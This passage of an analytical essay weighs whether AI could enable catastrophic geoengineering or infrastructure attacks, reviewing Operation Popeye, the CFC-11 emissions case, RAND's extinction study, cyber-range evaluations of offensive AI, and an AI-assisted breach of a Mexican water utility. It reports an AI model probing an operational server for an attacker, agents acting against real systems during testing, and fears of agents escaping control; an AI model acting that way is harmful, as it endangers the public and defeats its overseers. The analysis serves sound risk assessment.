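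Computers and satellites improved more than these men could have expected and made weather forecasts much better, but no known geophysical weapon followed. One reason is that an unstable system magnifies errors as well as deliberate pushes. If one small disturbance can turn into a storm, so can thousands of others that nobody has measured, and the attacker cannot predict where their own will lead. Better models reduce this problem but do not remove it. AI could still produce a surprise, but this precedent is a reason to doubt that faster simulation leads directly to control.

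MacDonald called one of his own schemes "admittedly far-fetched" and thought environmental weapons were very unlikely to be attractive in open conflict in the near future. He worried more about their secret use. He suggested that because weather is so irregular, a country might suffer years of drought without suspecting an enemy.

### Rainmaking over Vietnam

Operation Popeye is the clearest case of a country using the weather as a weapon. From 1967 to 1972, the United States' Air Weather Service seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to make the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of supply routes, too muddy for traffic. Fleming (2006), in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*, describes more than 2,600 flights at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. The aircraft flew from a base in Thailand without the Thai government's knowledge.

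Nobody knows how well it worked. The Pentagon estimated that rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average, according to Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*. But rainfall varies a great deal naturally, the planes flew during the monsoon season, and the Pentagon was assessing its own programme. In 2003 the US National Research Council found no convincing scientific proof that deliberate weather modification worked. In a 2017 experiment in Idaho, researchers used radar to trace snowfall to cloud seeding, but only in suitable clouds over a limited area.

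Peacetime rainmakers had run into the same difficulty. In 1950 New York City hired one to fill its reservoirs, and the city at first claimed that he had succeeded. After it received 169 claims for flood and other damage, worth over $2 million, it commissioned a survey to show that his seeding was ineffective. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel prizewinner who promoted cloud seeding, said that seeding had apparently changed the course of a hurricane, but a meteorologist pointed out that forecasters had predicted the turn anyway. If cloud seeders cannot tell whether they caused an event, their victims may not be able to prove it either, but attackers cannot learn from their attempts.

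Operation Popeye stayed secret for about four years, until the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed it in March 1971. The Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the war, confirmed his report a few months later. No foreign scientist had exposed the programme by noticing unusual rain. In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that no seeding was taking place over North Vietnam, without mentioning that it continued nearby. MacDonald later told Congress that the episode proved a democracy could use a new technology in covert operations without its people knowing. The episode also showed that the public would probably find out eventually, since a programme of that size needed pilots, ground crews and officials, any of whom might talk.

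### The 1977 convention

The scandal helped produce a treaty. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* credits American officials with approaching the Soviet Union, whereas Fleming says the Soviets took the initiative at the United Nations to embarrass the United States. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. It took effect in October 1978, when Laos, where the Americans had seeded clouds, became the twentieth country to ratify it.

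The Environmental Modification Convention forbids countries to use environmental modification against one another for hostile purposes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It covers any technique that deliberately manipulates natural processes to change the Earth, its atmosphere or outer space, so an attack on the ozone layer would qualify. The convention had 78 parties as of 2022 and has no permanent inspection body. Members must prevent violations on their own territory, but the treaty is unlikely to deter a group working in secret.

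A ban doesn't show that the banned weapon works, because governments give up a weapon most readily when they doubt that it will ever be useful. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, a critical article from the Vietnam era, acknowledged that there was not yet any evidence that anyone could use the more ambitious geophysical weapons. Cloud seeding is the only scheme for turning weather, oceans or the Earth's crust into weapons that the United States is known to have used on a large scale in war, and its effect was doubtful. American forces also destroyed vegetation in Vietnam with herbicides such as Agent Orange, but they sprayed plants directly rather than harnessing a natural force. As far as the public knows, the more ambitious geophysical schemes never got beyond planning.

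### The secret CFCs of the 2010s

A private group that wanted to damage the ozone layer would also have to hide its activities for years. The best evidence of how long it might be able to do so is an unexplained rise in CFC-11 emissions. The people responsible were probably trying to save money rather than harm anyone, but they had a reason to avoid attention because the Montreal Protocol had required CFC production to end by 2010.

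Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found from routine measurements by NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, that the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. The slowdown could have come from new emissions, or from changes in the winds that brought down less of the stratosphere's CFC-depleted air.

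Two other clues pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases, as it would if they came from the same region. Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the stratosphere might account for some of the apparent rise, in which case the true increase could be as little as half that. *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, a blog post by co-author Rigby, puts the increase at about 10,000 tonnes.

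Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s, which were around 350,000 tonnes a year. The monitoring network detected an increase in emissions equal to about 4 per cent of that peak, even though the gas was already spread throughout the atmosphere. The rise began in about 2012 or 2013 and the scientists published their evidence in May 2018, so the producers had operated for around five years before the evidence became public.

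In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China were using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. The following year a team led by Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities increased inspections and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

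People disagreed about how much harm this had done. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that the "rogue production" would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer if it continued. EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry body, replied that the emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect recovery even if they continued at the same level. EFCTC represents companies that make related chemicals, so it had an interest in playing down the problem. But the two views are fairly close, because a few years of extra emissions do little damage, while decades of growing production would do much more. The emissions soon fell, so they probably delayed recovery only slightly.

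The case partly supports the argument about AI and partly weakens it. A treaty and a monitoring network do not always catch offenders at once. Several companies broke a global ban for years, and what they released before they were exposed will remain in the air for decades. But they did very little damage in that time compared with a catastrophe. An attacker trying to do much more damage would have to emit far more, which would normally make both the emissions and their source easier to find. Scientists also measure ozone itself, so they might notice serious damage even before they knew its cause.

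The producers also had advantages an attacker would lack. They had paying customers, an existing industry to work in, and employees who could believe they were simply making foam.

### RAND's scenario for a deliberately overheated planet

RAND's study of human extinction, published in May 2025, considered a far more extreme attack, on the climate rather than the ozone layer. The researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that even if AI accelerated ordinary climate change, some people would survive by moving, to the poles if necessary. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, an attacker would need gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and remain in the atmosphere for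 hundreds or thousands of years. Industry can produce such gases in large quantities.

The scenario assumes that AI organises their production on an enormous scale while evading international monitoring. The Sociable lists three minimum requirements from RAND's report. The AI would have to be able to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. It would also need the objective of causing extinction, because nobody could do this much damage by accident.

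RAND concluded that malicious geoengineering was "a true extinction threat" and might disprove the hypothesis, but the researchers said it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The scenario is therefore weak support for the argument about AI, because they found a physical mechanism that could kill everyone but no reason why AI would make anyone much more able to use it. An organisation that already controlled that much chemical manufacturing and could keep its purpose secret would have done most of the difficult work.

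RAND also treated AI itself as the attacker, and its general list of requirements includes the ability to keep operating after the humans who maintain it have died. A human attacker would not need this ability and would already have the required objective, but would still need to control a vast industry and deceive its workers, regulators and neighbours. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control of humanity would be in no hurry, and such an AI would presumably have little need to hide. That may be true, but the objection hardly applies to people who use AI while the police and other governments are still functioning.

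The need for secrecy is the least convincing part of RAND's scenario. The CFC-11 producers ran a much smaller operation and stayed hidden for about five years. Scientists routinely measure many of the strongest greenhouse gases, and large factories use electricity and raw materials, employ people and produce waste. The gases and the factories would have to escape notice, or everyone who noticed them would have to believe a false explanation until it was too late to intervene.

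### Whether a state could do it

A state or a very large firm could overcome barriers that would stop a small group. Several governments could build the necessary factories and keep foreign inspectors out. Operation Popeye showed that a democracy can manipulate the weather in secret and mislead its legislature about it.

A state would have little reason to do this kind of damage, however, because ozone loss and global heating would harm its own people, crops and allies. A firm would also have little reason, since its customers would be among those harmed. A government with an apocalyptic ideology might not care, but it would need many engineers and officials to obey orders that would harm their own families. A state that wanted to threaten its enemies has better weapons, as NATO's planners eventually found.

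Governments are more likely to cause serious harm while pursuing another goal than by setting out to cause it. MacDonald foresaw that a country might warm or cool the whole Earth because its own climate would improve, even if others suffered. He thought that scientists knew too little to predict the result. RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* later found that countries still had no real consensus on when or how to use geoengineering, or on who should decide. Work on it has since accelerated "at a staggering pace", according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), which treats it as both a climate and a security issue. If one country's project coincided with a drought in another, the two might argue for years about the cause, as New York and its neighbours did over a few storms, but with the added risk of war.

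This is a real danger, and AI might increase it by making projects easier to plan or by giving governments too much confidence in their forecasts. But it differs from the argument's central case, which requires someone who intends mass harm. The people able to alter the climate don't seem to be the ones who want to ruin it. AI advice could do little to change that, because the countries that can afford such projects already have atmospheric scientists.

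### Harm short of extinction

RAND's scenario was an attack that kills everyone. The difficulty of doing that does not show that lesser environmental attacks are impossible, and an attack could kill far fewer people and still be among the worst events in history. This is a stronger reply than the one about states. A loss of ozone several times larger than the one CFCs caused would lead to many more skin cancers and might seriously damage crops and marine life. A few years of disrupted rainfall across a major farming region could cause a famine.

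Even with a lower bar, such attacks remain out of reach for a small group. The CFC industry took decades to thin global ozone by about 5 per cent, and the secret production of the 2010s may have had no significant effect on recovery. Nearly all of the wide range of possible harms between those two would still require heavy industry. The smallest harms are easier to cause but are not catastrophic. For example, a group that could muddy a road by seeding clouds, which is itself uncertain, would still be far from able to cause a famine.

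Environmental damage of this kind is also slow. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, and the resulting cancers appear decades later, as small increases in a common disease. This would frustrate a terrorist who wanted publicity or a quick victory. An apocalyptic cult might be more patient. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, kept trying after repeated failures. But such a cult would have to stay hidden, solvent and united for many years, and Aum drew police attention well before it achieved anything on that scale.

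### What AI advice could change

The chemistry of ozone depletion, for which Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize, has been public since 1974 and is now in school textbooks. Hundreds of millions of people have long had this knowledge, yet no known group has attempted an attack, which is evidence against premise 2's claim that ignorance is the main obstacle. Perhaps nobody has wanted to, but anyone who did would soon have discovered that understanding the reaction was a very small part of the work.

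AI advice could lower some of the remaining barriers by explaining atmospheric science to a beginner or helping a chemist with an unfamiliar manufacturing process, and it might improve simulations of a release's effects. This would save time and salaries, but it would not supply factories, raw materials, energy, transport or years without interference, which the history of CFCs suggests are most of what an attacker would need. A state or chemical company with these resources would already have experts, so it would learn less from an AI system than the people least able to act on the advice.

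AI agents that could run a business would help an attacker more than a chatbot that knew more chemistry, because they could replace managers and office staff who might question what the business was doing. People would still have to do the physical work. That may change as factories become more automated, but the factories will remain visible and expensive.

A new method that did not need heavy industry would completely change this assessment. It would require a multiplier far more powerful than chlorine's cycle, or a natural instability of the kind MacDonald hoped nobody would find. Cold War researchers spent decades looking for such instabilities with the resources of superpowers, and are not known to have found one that worked as a weapon. They could have missed something that a more thorough search using AI might find. But the people using AI could not test a global effect without causing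 it, and the effects of a small trial of anything weaker would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weather.

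## Disruption of power, water and other critical systems

Breaking into a power company's computers requires no factories, aircraft or tonnes of gas. Much of the work is digital, so an AI system could do it instead of explaining it to a person, and an attacker can rehearse parts of it on copies of the software. The argument about AI is therefore stronger for infrastructure than for the atmosphere. But people suffer when pumps and other machines stop for a long time, and past attackers have found that much harder to achieve than getting into the computers.

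### From an office computer to a lasting outage

A utility usually has an office network for email, billing and payroll, and separate *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. The two are rarely fully separate, because managers want to see on their office screens how much water or power the company is supplying.

Intruders who enter a utility's office network can steal records, or lock files and demand a ransom. If they reach the operational technology, they may be able to switch equipment off, but staff can often switch it back on. To cause physical damage, they must also understand the machinery and get past its safety devices. Even then, the utility can repair or replace what they broke. To cause a prolonged outage, they would have to prevent recovery too, despite the utility's repair crews, its spare parts and help from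 neighbouring utilities. A headline about a "hacked" water company could describe any of these situations.

### How far past attackers got

The best-known attacks on industrial systems varied widely in sophistication, and their effects did not vary in the same way.

| Attack | Attacker | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Reportedly the United States and Israel | Several years | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant | Iran replaced them within about a year |
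| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Russian military hackers, according to Western governments | At least six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | The same group | Probably months | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | Hackers with links to a Russian state institute, according to the US government | Probably years | A Saudi petrochemical plant shut down | The plant restarted, with no reported damage |
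| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A criminal gang | About a week | Fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States | The pipeline restarted after about five days |

Stuxnet did the most physical damage. Its designers wrote it for the equipment at one Iranian plant and reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges. This precision let it wreck centrifuges at the plant, but it also meant that Stuxnet broke no machinery when it spread to tens of thousands of other computers.

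In 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power for a few hours. Crews restored it by hand at the substations, but the companies needed much longer to repair their computers. The following year, the same group used software written specifically for electrical grids, but caused a shorter outage. Investigators later concluded that the hackers had probably also hoped to damage equipment, but had failed.

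Triton was the most alarming attempt because the intruders tampered with the safety system designed to shut the plant down before an explosion or gas leak. They could have killed people, but the system shut the plant down, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline was the least sophisticated of these attacks but had the widest effect. A gang used a stolen password to get into the company's office network, and investigators found no evidence that it reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. About 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast normally flows through it, and panicking drivers emptied thousands of filling stations. An AI system that helped more gangs break into office networks could therefore cause more outages like this one, even if it could not help them attack industrial machinery.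 But such outages end when the company decides that it is safe to restart.

The other four attacks are usually attributed to states, which already employ experts. Criminals have less expertise, but they want victims who can pay, and the gang behind the Colonial attack said afterwards that it had not meant to cause problems for society. The earlier reasoning about motive and skill applies here too, because most of the known skill belongs to people who have not sought mass death.

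States are still interested in disrupting critical systems. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, of destructive activity against both office systems and industrial devices in the Polish energy sector in December 2025.

### What large blackouts did

Accidents have caused far larger outages than any known cyberattack. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off, while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the control room. Other lines overloaded over the next few hours, then the failure spread within minutes across parts of eight American states and Ontario. Some 50 million people lost power. Most had it back within two days, but some Americans waited four days, and Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. The official American and Canadian investigation estimated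 that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Epidemiologists later estimated that about 90 more people than usual had died in New York City.

On 28 April 2025, voltage on the Spanish grid rose out of control, power stations disconnected, and within seconds mainland Spain and Portugal, where almost 60 million people live, lost nearly all their electricity. Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric stations and with power from France and Morocco. Most of Portugal had electricity again by about midnight, and Spain by about four in the morning, some 16 hours after the failure. Several people died, some from generator fumes at home. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

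These failures started small and spread widely, which might encourage an attacker. But power returned fairly quickly because most of the equipment had survived. Protective devices disconnect lines and generators before they are badly damaged. This makes a blackout spread, but it also leaves engineers with working machines to restart the system.

### AI on simulated company networks

AI could most plausibly help attackers by shortening their preparation, which took the hackers in Ukraine months. Researchers study this on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which people or AI systems practise attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours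 to complete them.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts.

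With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be luck alone. A better sign of progress is that the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, in three of ten attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI had warned against concluding much from that failure because the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test hardly measured its ability with industrial controls.

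These ranges are easier than real targets because they simulate small networks with no security staff, the model starts with access, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. The hackers in Ukraine had to stay unnoticed for half a year. A competent security team might catch a model that compromises an undefended network in a few hours on the first day, or the model might finish before anyone reacted. These tests cannot show which would happen.

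AISI responded by building harder ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

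Zero Energy imitates the office network of a commercial research company and, despite its name, contains no power station. It again had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). His second point matters more to a small water company with one overworked technician. The NCSC urged organisations to review their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

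Models are improving so quickly that no single result remains a good guide for long. AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that leading models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but every version of the analysis has found that the length is increasing.

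Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos can do. One of their points, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it is not very reassuring about the danger, because a capability is harder to control when two companies have it than when one does.

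### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

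There was strong evidence that AI could find and exploit unknown flaws, at least in ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. After OpenAI's experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The experts monitored the test for safety but gave Astra no ideas.

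Irregular, an outside laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, describes no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection, and Astra scored 52 per cent to Sol's 51. The lack of much improvement in avoiding detection matters for infrastructure, where an intruder may have to stay hidden for a long time while studying unfamiliar machinery before doing anything to it.

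OpenAI lists the disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophes that its safeguards should prevent. But the tests behind Astra's rating mostly concern browsers, operating systems and other general software. They are good evidence that Astra could help someone get into a utility's computers and move around inside them, but much weaker evidence that it could help damage a turbine or cause a long blackout in a city.

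The public cannot freely use these abilities. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of monitoring should catch some of the rest. These safeguards make misuse harder for criminals and amateurs, but they would not restrict a government with a comparable model of its own.

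### AI and industrial controllers

Two studies have tested AI more directly on operational technology. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks in simulated electrical substations. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved about 86 per cent. The models were good at reading files that describe a substation, but did worse at changing the state of a live system unless they had specialised tools.

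Zhou and colleagues ran a more physically realistic test, connecting commercial industrial controllers to computer simulations of small processes, such as keeping a tank at the right temperature. They gave AI agents network access to a controller and a harmful goal, but no information about how to communicate with the controller or how its program worked. In 75 of 240 runs (31 per cent), an agent pushed the process into the harmful state and held it there for 30 seconds. In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the controller. But the agents succeeded at least once against every combination of controller and process.

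This is the most worrying industrial result for premise 2. Attackers have traditionally needed specialists who understood a particular plant, but these agents worked out some of that knowledge by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that obscure equipment slows attackers but should not count as lasting protection.

An attacker would have much less room for trial and error in a real plant. The experiment did not include operators who might notice strange behaviour and intervene, and it did not test damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant. The simulated tank was at the wrong temperature for half a minute, which is far less serious than a regional blackout. Still, an attacker who already has access to a controller now seems to need less expertise than the teams behind Stuxnet and Triton did.

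The security company Frenos, which sells protection against attacks on infrastructure, ran a larger set of tests. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models wrote workable plans against simulated water and power systems about nine times out of ten. The best foreign open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, did so 36 per cent of the time. But Frenos also said that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, so some of these plans may not have been workable. Nobody carried out the plans in a real plant, so they have the same weakness as the written plans in RAND's biological trial.

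### A water utility in Mexico

The clearest documented case of an attacker using AI against a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into several government organisations and stole huge numbers of civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage company for the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reconstructs the attack from more than 350 recovered files, most of them harmful programs that AI had written.

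The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models mainly to analyse the stolen data. Nothing suggests that the attacker had planned to target industrial equipment or knew much about it. While exploring the company's office network, Claude identified a server connected to the operational systems, judged it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It tried to log in but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the machinery.

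In a small way, this was AI-assisted discovery, because the system pointed its user to a target the user had apparently not considered. It also took only hours to produce tools that would normally take days or weeks. But the techniques were already public, and an experienced hacker would probably have noticed the same server. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the attackers got into several of the organisations by manual methods, so AI was not essential even to the thefts. Login protection was enough to stop the most dangerous part of the operation.

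Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that talk of AI agents shutting down infrastructure by themselves went beyond anything it had seen in real attacks. This judgement deserves some weight because Dragos sells industrial security and has no commercial reason to play down the danger. However, it is a little dated, since the attack took place before the release of Mythos Preview or Astra.

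According to The Jakarta Post, other recent victims of AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. None of these attacks sabotaged a power or water system. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts a 2026 incident in which AI agents acted against real systems during testing, one of several incidents across the industry that the operators had not intended.

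### Whether defenders can keep up

Premise 5, that defences will not adapt in time, is harder to judge for infrastructure than for most other targets, because the same discovery helps both attackers and defenders. If AI finds a software flaw, the software's maker can fix it for every customer at once. Defenders may also get the best models first. Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the affected programs' maintainers.

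A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the NCSC now advises them to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. This is difficult in an office and harder in a plant. *SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists the reasons: the equipment is often old, it has to run continuously, and engineers have few opportunities to test changes. A water company cannot install an untested update on its pump controllers, because a bad update might stop the water as effectively as an attack.

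This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of faster attacks. Suppose a supplier announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day. Attackers need 60 days to turn the announcement into a working attack without AI, but only two days with it. An office installs the fix after ten days, while a plant waits 365 days for its annual shutdown.

| | Days exposed without AI | Days exposed with AI |
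|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Plant | 365 − 60 = 305 | 365 − 2 = 363 |

AI makes a safe office vulnerable, but it lengthens the plant's exposure by less than a fifth, because the plant was already vulnerable for most of the year. If attackers needed only unfixed flaws, damaging attacks on plants would have been common for a long time. Something else must have kept them rare, perhaps the difficulty of reaching the controls, attackers' ignorance of the machinery or their lack of interest. AI could make the controls easier to reach and help attackers understand the machinery, and the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that it has begun to help with the machinery. These effects are a better reason for concern than the speed at which AI finds flaws.

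Defenders also have protections that do not depend on software. Staff who can open valves and close switches by hand can restore a service while the computers are still useless, as the Ukrainians did. It also helps that utilities differ. Suppose that a country has ten separate electricity companies, and that an attack on any one of them has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

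0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 1 in 170,000. If all ten use the same product and the attack works either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 30 per cent. Real grids fall somewhere between these extremes. Companies buy from many suppliers, but some products are almost universal, and a failure in one region can spread along the wires to the next.

Thapa and colleagues fear that utilities will become more alike as they adopt AI, because otherwise unrelated organisations may come to depend on the same few models and suppliers. Shared software has already caused accidental disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days, partly because technicians could repair the machines by hand, one at a time.

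So premise 5 is plausible for poorly defended offices, which probably include those of many small utilities. It is less convincing for the supply of power and water itself, as long as utilities keep the staff and equipment to operate without their computers. They could lose that ability, because automation saves money and manual skills fade when nobody uses them.

### When an outage becomes a catastrophe

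Most people can cope with a day without electricity, though some die. The danger grows when an outage covers a large area and lasts for weeks, because the failure of one service then causes others to fail. Water companies need power for their pumps, hospitals need fuel for their generators, filling stations need power to sell the fuel, and repair crews need all of these as well as working telephones. Neighbouring areas can help when a failure is local, but not when it has affected them too.

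Puerto Rico gives some idea of how deadly the loss of a power grid can be. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the first six months or so, roughly one in 1,100 of the island's population of about 3.3 million. At the same rate, a country of 60 million would lose about 54,000 people.

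This is only a rough guide. The hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, so the lack of power did not cause all the deaths. But the mainland United States sent crews and supplies, and a whole country without power might have nobody able to help on that scale. Either way, the harm would be appalling for that country but would fall short of a global catastrophe.

To cause an outage this long with a cyberattack, attackers would probably have to destroy large, custom-made equipment at many sites or keep returning to undo the repairs. Replacements for such equipment can take a year or more to arrive. Stuxnet, the only attack in the table that destroyed machinery, took years to prepare and affected one plant. An attack could also coincide with a storm, a heatwave or a war, when crews and spare parts are already scarce.

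Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI could remove the limit on how many sites an attacker can hit, because software can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition. This is a persuasive reply to the point about labour, since a thousand copies of a capable agent cost far less than a thousand skilled hackers. The copies would still face different machinery at each site, however. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents because threatening to cut off electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce an opponent, and they worry most about an agent that escapes its makers' control. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They recommend, among other remedies, investing in backup systems that do not depend on computers.

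A state at war can destroy a power station without hacking it. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have caused repeated and prolonged power cuts across Ukraine, far worse than anything Russian hackers achieved there in 2015 or 2016. The Ukrainian state has kept functioning, with a great deal of foreign equipment and constant repairs. A terrorist group has no such arsenal, so AI could add more to its abilities than to a state's. On present evidence, the most likely result of an AI-assisted attack by such a group is a stolen database or an outage lasting hours or days. To do much worse, the group would need AI that could reliably damage many kinds of machinery in well-defended plants, and no published test has come close to demonstrating that ability.

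## How analysts judge whether such attacks are plausible

Nobody can fully test a catastrophic attack without carrying it out, so analysts judge its plausibility indirectly. They test AI systems on safe parts of the work, split the risk into quantities they can estimate, try to write down a scenario that would succeed, or ask experts for their opinions. Most of the results are narrower than an estimate of how likely an attack is, though people often quote them as if they were one.

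Analysts may build a threat model only to show that a danger deserves attention. Bales compares his to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to be worth preventing, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. His model is conditional on AI becoming much more capable and widespread while no single actor dominates the world, which he assumes without argument. He also concentrates on how things could go wrong, so he leaves aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. This approach is sensible for finding dangers but poorly suited to ranking them, and his conclusion is not a forecast.

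### Testing a claim in stages

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a more systematic way to examine whether people are likely to use an AI system, X, for a malicious purpose, Y. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether X can do Y even once. At the performance stage, they ask how well, reliably and cheaply X does Y, and whether other tools would do as well. Finally, they look for evidence that people are using X for Y.

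Testers usually assess plausibility by red-teaming, or acting as a malicious user. They do not have to carry out the attack itself, since success at a similar task may be enough. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, because extra training or better software can improve a model after the test. A failed test is hard to interpret because the model may be incapable or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. In one experiment Goldstein and Sastry cite, adding "Take a deep breath" to the request improved a model's performance.

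A plausible use may still not interest an attacker. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four germs that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine. Uplift trials make that comparison, and they belong to the performance stage. An attacker also gains little from an expensive, unreliable system that works no better than existing software.

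People often use technologies in ways analysts did not expect. In the 1980s, American officials worried that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry therefore recommend recording who used a system, what for and how often. The record will always be incomplete, because competent attackers hide, and those who get caught may differ from the rest. It is also a poor guide to how people will use the next model, which may help some who got nothing from the last one.

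The framework can be applied to two claims from the earlier sections, neither of which Goldstein and Sastry discuss.

| Stage | AI could enable a small group to cause serious ozone loss | AI could enable a group without industrial expertise to cause a blackout lasting weeks |
|---|---|---|
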